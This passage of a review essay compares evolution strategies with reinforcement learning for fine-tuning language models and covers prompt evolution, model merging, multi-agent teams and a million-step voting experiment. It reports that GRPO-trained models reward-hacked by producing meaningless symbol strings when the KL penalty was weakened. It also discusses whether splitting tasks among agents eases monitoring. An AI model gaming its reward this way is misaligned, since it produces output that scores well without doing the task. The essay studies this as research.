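Qiu and colleagues also measured each trained model's KL divergence from the original, which shows how much its probabilities for the next token had changed. A low value suggests that the model has kept its earlier abilities. They ran every setting four times. The table gives averages and standard deviations for each method's highest-reward setting. Rewards near 1 are good.

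| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| ES | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |

ES earned about the same reward as GRPO while changing the model half as much, and its results varied much less between runs. A gentler ES setting scored 0.889 with a divergence of 0.274. Only GRPO had a penalty for moving away from the original model. When Qiu and colleagues removed or weakened that penalty, the model hacked the reward in some runs by producing short strings of meaningless symbols. They saw no reward hacking in any ES run.

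They attribute this to ES scoring a neighbourhood of weights. A trick that works only at one exact setting adds little to the score when most nearby copies can't perform it. RL also samples every token at random, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that happens to raise the reward, and it then makes that symbol more likely.

The argument is plausible, but it applies only to fragile tricks. If every nearby copy can exploit a flaw in the reward, ES will learn to exploit it too. The evidence for a general claim about safety is also very limited. Training used two questions, 3 + 5 and whether penguins can fly, and the test used eight. A stronger penalty also stopped the hacking in GRPO, though finding the right strength took some searching.

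### Jagged rewards and superintelligence

Qiu and colleagues hypothesise a broader explanation for the results. When only the final answer counts, a tiny change in the weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the reward is jagged, with abrupt jumps between nearby weights. ES averages over nearby weights, which smooths these jumps directly. RL averages over randomly chosen tokens, and its estimate of the best direction to change the weights becomes noisier as answers get longer. The researchers expect larger models to have more jagged rewards, which would favour ES further.

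The revised Countdown scores fit this hypothesis only loosely. ES's lead over the best RL result was one or two points on the smallest model in each family and nine or ten on the largest, but its biggest lead was on Qwen 3B. The smallest models also score poorly with every method, which leaves less room for a gap between methods. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the hypothesis.

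They also suggest that ES "may be a necessary ingredient for superintelligence" because it doesn't need process rewards, which score the intermediate steps of a solution. A system trained to copy human steps might never go far beyond them, whereas one judged only on results could find its own. But GRPO can also learn from final results alone, as it did in the comparisons above, so the argument favors search over imitation without favoring ES over RL.

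ES has a clearer advantage when the reward can't be assigned to a single answer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes training a model to judge its own knowledge. The score depends on how the model's answers to questions relate to its separate statements about whether it knows the answers. Standard gradient training works on individual examples, which makes such a relationship awkward to train. ES requires only one overall score for each copy of the model, however that score is calculated.

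### Forgetting earlier skills

Abdi and colleagues at Berkeley mainly wanted to know whether a model loses old skills as it gains a new one. While training Qwen 1.5B on Countdown, they repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Its HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 10% from its best level under ES but stayed steady under GRPO. ES had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but further training with ES kept lowering the model's HellaSwag accuracy.

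They attribute the problem to the size of the weight changes. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. GRPO left roughly 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES altered most of them.

This need not conflict with the conciseness experiment, where ES changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did, because weights can move a long way without much effect on the output. Qiu and colleagues had noticed that the weight changes in most of their ES models were almost indistinguishable from a random walk. Much of the movement is noise that 30 copies are too few to cancel out. Ba and colleagues found that the largest changes, a small share of the total, accounted for the improvement on the trained task. The rest may do little to the new skill but could still harm old ones. The conciseness experiment might have missed such harm because it measured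 divergence only on short questions like those in training.

In a June post, Miikkulainen's group acknowledged that several papers had found more forgetting with ES than with RL (Cognizant, 2026). Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) had responded to those findings a few days earlier in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. According to the lab's summary, *Preventing Forgetting in LLM Training with Evolution Strategies*, they argue that the old skill drifts and often recovers as ES training continues, and that RL can cause the same drift. Recovery would show that the knowledge was still in the model, but a version chosen for release might come from a point in training when the old skill was weak.

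Ba and colleagues, who are independent of both groups, tested other skills after ES training and found them largely intact when the training settings were suitable. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to a small set of examples. The Berkeley experiments used only 200 examples per task and tested only one older skill. Forgetting therefore seems to be a risk of long ES runs on little data, but it can probably be avoided.

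### One answer or many

The more recent comparisons, which have changed the case for ES, measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, as well as the accuracy of a single answer. Suppose one model always solves six problems out of ten and never solves the others, so it scores 60% however often it tries. Another model, with a 50% chance on every problem, scores 50% with one answer but 94% with four. The second model is more useful when a program can check the answers, as it often can in coding or formal mathematics.

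In its largest test of ES so far, published in August 2026, Miikkulainen's group trained models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, *Beyond the Best Guess*, 2026). On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, RL usually did better when models gave one answer per problem, the two methods were level at about two answers, and ES did better with more. With enough answers, some RL models did worse than the original models they were trained from, but ES models did not.

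On harder problems, Hayes and colleagues counted what a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model gained and lost in training. The RL model in this comparison was OatZero, which another team had trained and released.

| Test | Gained with ES | Gained with RL | Lost with ES | Lost with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

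On more than a quarter of the problems that RL lost, the RL model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. When the ES model failed, its answers varied more, so further attempts were more likely to succeed. ES also did better when there was no checker and the most common answer was taken as final. With this kind of voting, the RL model did worse than the original model on two of the three tests.

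These losses are all in mathematics, the subject of the training, so they don't show whether ES damages unrelated skills. On the harder problems, Hayes and colleagues also relied on RL models that other people had trained for other purposes. They mention several RL methods designed to keep answers varied but did not compare ES with them.

Independent experiments had similar results. Ba and colleagues gave ES and GRPO equal amounts of computation. Because GRPO's gradient calculations require so much computation, ES could use 32 altered copies for every eight GRPO answers. GRPO improved single answers more, on average, while ES did better with 16 or 32 answers. After training on the easier of two problem sets, GRPO did worse than the original model at both 16 and 32 answers in 15 of 18 comparisons.

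They also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose two copies have success rates of 20% and 80% on a problem. One answer from each gives an 84% chance of at least one success, while two answers from a single model with the average rate of 50% give 75%. In general, if the copies have success rates p₁ to p_N with average p̄,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) ≥ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᴺ.

However, ES discards the copies and keeps one model. Ba and colleagues prove that this model improves on the previous one if the better copies have a large enough advantage and the update preserves most of it. Their experiments suggest that this often happens, but the inequality alone doesn't guarantee it.

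This evidence, which comes from both inside and outside Miikkulainen's group, supports his view that RL narrows what a model can find. It also replaces the original claim that ES is simply more accurate. Well-tuned RL is still a reasonable choice for someone who needs one good answer, but ES is worth trying if they can check dozens. Ba and colleagues also split the training between the two methods, in both orders, and report that this combines GRPO's strength on single answers with ES's strength on many.

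## Evolving prompts, merged models and teams of agents

Evolution strategies move one model in small steps, so they don't test Miikkulainen's case for populations and crossover. Prompt evolution comes closer by breeding new prompts from a population, and model merging does so by combining several models into one. Miikkulainen presents both methods in his lectures and book, but other groups developed them. His own laboratory has worked mainly on teams of agents, where there is the least evidence that evolution helps.

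### Breeding prompts

The wording of a prompt affects how well an LLM does a task, and people usually improve it by trial and error. Guo and colleagues automated the process in *EvoPrompt* (2023). Their program starts with a set of prompts based partly on human attempts, and scores each by how well an LLM answers a set of development questions with it. It then picks two of the better prompts and asks an LLM to cross them and mutate the result.

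In an example from Tang and Miikkulainen, the task is to label a sentence as positive or negative. One parent prompt tells the model that it is a categoriser whose mission is to identify the sentiment of a text. The other asks for one of two labels and nothing else. The LLM first combines them into an instruction that states the mission and names the labels. It then rewords this as "Determine the sentiment of the given sentence and assign a label", followed by the two labels. This is close to language model crossover, except that the LLM receives explicit instructions to combine the parents instead of a list to continue.

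Guo and colleagues also tried differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. They tested both versions with GPT-3.5 on 22 difficult reasoning tasks and compared them with a standard prompt that asks the model to think step by step.

| Version | Average gain | Largest gain on a task |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (crossover, then mutation) | 2.5% | 15% |
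| Differential evolution | 3.5% | 25% |

Tang and Miikkulainen's book chapter gives both the average and the largest gains, but their lecture slides give only the largest. The averages better indicate what a user should expect. Even if only one task gained the full 25%, the other 21 gained about 2.5% on average. The development questions also came from the test set, which would inflate the gains if the final scores included them.

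EvoPrompt depends on a fixed, hand-written instruction for crossing and mutating prompts. Promptbreeder, by Fernando and colleagues (2023), evolves the mutation instructions too. Each member of its population pairs a task prompt with a mutation prompt, such as "Change this instruction to make it more fun". The program compares two members on a batch of questions and replaces the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Usually the LLM applies the mutation prompt to the task prompt. Sometimes it rewrites the mutation prompt instead, or uses the working for a solved problem to write a task prompt that might have led to it.

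A mutation prompt has no score of its own and survives only if the task prompts paired with it do well, so one unlucky rewrite can eliminate a good one. Even so, Promptbreeder beat a leading hand-designed prompting method on almost every dataset in tests with PaLM 2. On a hate-speech classification task, it reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for a manually designed prompt.

The winning entry for hate speech was a pair of long prompts used in sequence. They define hate speech and tell the model to identify the target group, find the harmful language and consider the context. They also contain unneeded text, including a stray "7 :" and a second definition of hate speech, because selection removes only what lowers the score. Much of the gain could have come from spelling out the criteria, which a person could also do. A fairer test would compare the evolved prompts with equally detailed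 ones written by hand.

These systems date from 2023, and later ones evolve more than the wording of prompts. *Evolving Excellence* describes ARTEMIS, a platform that evolves an agent's prompts, tool descriptions and settings together, on the grounds that tuning each part separately misses how they depend on one another. But searching over more parts also creates more chances to select a candidate that scored well by luck. Gideoni and colleagues saw this in procedures that search methods had designed for answering mathematics questions, and evolved prompts carry a similar risk when the program selects them using a small set of questions.

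The gains from EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder are also measured against other prompts, so they don't show how prompt evolution compares with RL. Prompt evolution has a clear advantage over RL and evolution strategies because it doesn't change the model's weights. It therefore can't make the model forget an earlier skill, and a user can undo it by deleting the prompt.

### Merging models

Developers often fine-tune the same open model for different purposes, so one version may be good at Japanese and another at mathematics. Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI (2024) used evolution to combine such models without further gradient training. Each candidate is a recipe for merging the models. The program builds the merged model, has it answer questions, and uses its accuracy as the recipe's fitness.

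One kind of recipe mixes the models' weights. If a particular weight is 0.6 in the Japanese model and 0.2 in the mathematics model, a 70:30 mixture gives 0.48. The models must have matching architectures, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The ratio can differ from layer to layer, and evolution searches for a good set of ratios.

The other kind of recipe leaves the weights unchanged and changes which layers the merged model uses, and in what order. An LLM processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. A merged model might use several layers from the Japanese model, switch to the mathematics model and then switch back. With three models of 32 layers each, there are 96 layers to choose from, and if layers could repeat, there would be about 10^63 ways to fill 32 places, far too many to try by hand. Evolution can also use both kinds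 of recipe in one merger.

Akiba and colleagues built their Japanese mathematics model by combining Shisa-Gamma, a Japanese model, with two mathematics models, WizardMath and Abel. Tang and Miikkulainen report that the search took 100 to 150 generations and that the result clearly outperformed all three parents. Their diagram of the method shows five accuracies without naming the models. Judging by their order, these appear to be 18% and 31% for two of the parents, 52% for mixing weights, 36% for rearranging layers and 56% for doing both. If so, mixing weights produced most of the improvement, and rearranging layers added little.

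The same method joined a Japanese LLM to a model that interprets images. The merged model picked up some Japanese culture, such as calling a green traffic light blue.

Merging supports Miikkulainen's view of recombination better than evolution strategies do. As with the XPRIZE strategies, the search began with good material that people had made separately, and the merged model could do something that none of its parents did well. But this doesn't show that evolution was the best way to find the recipe. Showing that would require comparisons with randomly chosen recipes and with ordinary fine-tuning on Japanese mathematics, each using the same amount of computation.

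### Who writes the agents' roles?

In their 2026 tutorial, Miikkulainen and colleagues also propose evolving the interactions between several LLMs, and give "roles for collaborative problem solving" as an example. They cite *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated software company with five agents. A product manager turns the user's request into requirements, an architect designs the program, a project manager divides up the work, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer tests it. Hong and colleagues wrote these roles themselves instead of evolving them, and took the order of work from human software teams.

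An appendix describes a version in which the agents revise some of their own instructions. Before each new project, every agent reviews feedback from earlier projects and updates the constraints on its role. This is learning from feedback rather than evolution, because there are no competing versions of the team and no selection between them.

MetaGPT gives a reason to search for better teams. Hong and colleagues removed some roles and scored how well the resulting software ran, on a scale from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless).

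| Agents | Software score | Manual corrections | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | $1.39 |

Adding either an architect or a project manager to the two-agent team made little difference to the score, but adding both doubled it. A search that tested one new role at a time might therefore discard a role that is valuable in combination with another. Miikkulainen recommends using populations for this kind of problem. The scores are averages over only two tasks.

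Other researchers have also applied evolution to agents. According to *Evolutionary Generation of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), EvoAgent mutates agents' prompts and roles, but it evolves each agent individually rather than the team as a whole. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentBreeder, which groups designs by behaviour so that different kinds can survive, much as MAP-Elites does with robots. AgentBreeder selects for both safety and capability, which worked better than selecting for a single objective. According to the same survey, the most common way to improve such systems is reinforcement learning on the agents' own parameters, followed by having LLMs reflect on their results.

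### Learning to run an amusement park

Miikkulainen's laboratory has software that could support research on evolved teams. In *Open sourcing the Neuro-SAN multiagent software*, Miikkulainen (2025) announced the release of Neuro-SAN, the laboratory's tool for building coordinated groups of LLMs and other agents. But none of the projects in the laboratory's May 2026 research round-up, *Latest AI Research & Innovations* (Cognizant AI Lab, 2026), evolves the roles of an LLM team to improve its performance on a task.

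Agents do reproduce in one of those projects, *TerraLingua* (2026), by Paolo, Warner and colleagues including Miikkulainen. It places LLM agents with limited lifespans on a grid, where they gather energy, communicate and leave behind texts that outlast them. The agents developed cooperative norms and a division of labour, and attempted governance. They have no assigned task, so the experiment can show how a society of LLMs changes but not whether evolution makes a team better at a job.

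Cognizant's *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the laboratory's closest result to an evolved team, a system that plays a business simulation. It runs an amusement park for 100 simulated days and makes one decision a day. Six specialist agents, covering areas such as rides, staff and research, each suggest two actions, and a coordinator chooses one. Ordinary code checks that the park can afford the action and that the rules allow it.

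Between games, a separate planning network proposes up to three new strategies. Each includes a rule to follow, a result that would confirm it and one that would refute it. The planner checks them against the game's log, keeps the confirmed rules and drops the refuted ones. The best overall plan so far becomes the starting point for the next game. The models' weights and the agents' roles never change.

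The system's score rose from 12,121 in the first game to 331,642 in the fifth, then fell to 195,812 in the sixth. The system then went back to the plan from the fifth game and scored 483,019 in the seventh. It took first place among AI systems on the benchmark's leaderboard.

This process has variation, selection and inheritance, but it keeps only one best plan and tries changes around it, which makes it a hill-climber in Miikkulainen's terms. The seven games also formed a single series, with no matching series played with the memory switched off. The nearly 40-fold increase is unlikely to be luck alone, but a 41% drop between consecutive games shows how much the score can vary. Cognizant leaves redesigning the agent network itself, and therefore evolving the agents' roles, to future work.

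### A million steps without an error

Using a different approach, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) produced the laboratory's most striking result with many agents. Miikkulainen is the last of the nine authors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used LLMs to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Leading models in 2025 could usually manage five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more were added.

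Long tasks are difficult because errors accumulate. A model that makes the right move 99.9% of the time has almost no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this in three ways.

1. **One move per agent.** Each agent receives the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the resulting position, which the program passes to the next agent. No agent has to read a long history.
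2. **Voting.** Several agents answer the same step independently, and the program keeps asking until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes.
3. **Discarding suspect answers.** The program throws out any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and asks again.

To estimate how large a lead they needed, they assumed that the correct answer competes with a single wrong one. If each vote is correct with probability p, the chance of completing s steps without an error is

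(1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ))ˢ.

For p = 0.999 and 20 disks, this gives:

| Lead required, k | Chance of a wrong decision at each step | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | effectively zero |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step. Voting on many moves at once would work badly because independent answers of that length would rarely match exactly.

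The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If the model gets a particular position wrong every time, more votes can confirm the wrong answer. Discarding suspect answers helped mainly with this problem. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting. In sample answers for that step, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

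In the full run, the system used GPT-4.1-mini with a required lead of three votes and made every move correctly. Meyerson and colleagues chose this small model because it had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models they compared. Small models made about as few errors per step as more advanced reasoning models, and the most expensive reasoning models would have cost more even if they had never made a mistake.

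No part of the system is evolutionary. Every agent uses the same LLM and instructions, and differs only in the position it receives. The program selects among the agents' answers but doesn't generate new variants from them. Voting cancels out the variation that evolution would need to find something new. The agents also don't have distinct roles like MetaGPT's, so the system's success isn't evidence for evolving such roles.

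Models trained with evolution strategies might suit this kind of voting. Voting works best when a model's wrong answers differ, and Hayes and colleagues found that these models repeated the same wrong answer less often than an RL model did. The million-step experiment used an ordinary commercial model and didn't test the idea.

The result shows that redundancy can make unreliable agents extremely reliable when someone already knows how to divide the task and each step has a clear correct answer. Here the prompt supplied the whole strategy. If the smallest disk moved last, the agent makes the only legal move with another disk; otherwise, it moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise. A short program could do the same. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether LLMs can carry out a plan, not whether they can devise one.

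They also suggest that dividing work this finely could make AI safer, because each agent would know little and be easier to monitor. The puzzle can't test that claim, since it contains nothing harmful to notice. A harmful project could also consist of steps that each look innocent on their own.

Most useful work doesn't come with a list of correct steps. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues had agents divide the problem themselves and vote on both the divisions and the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The LLM proposed the divisions and the agents chose between them by vote, but evolution might help search for good ways to divide an unfamiliar task.
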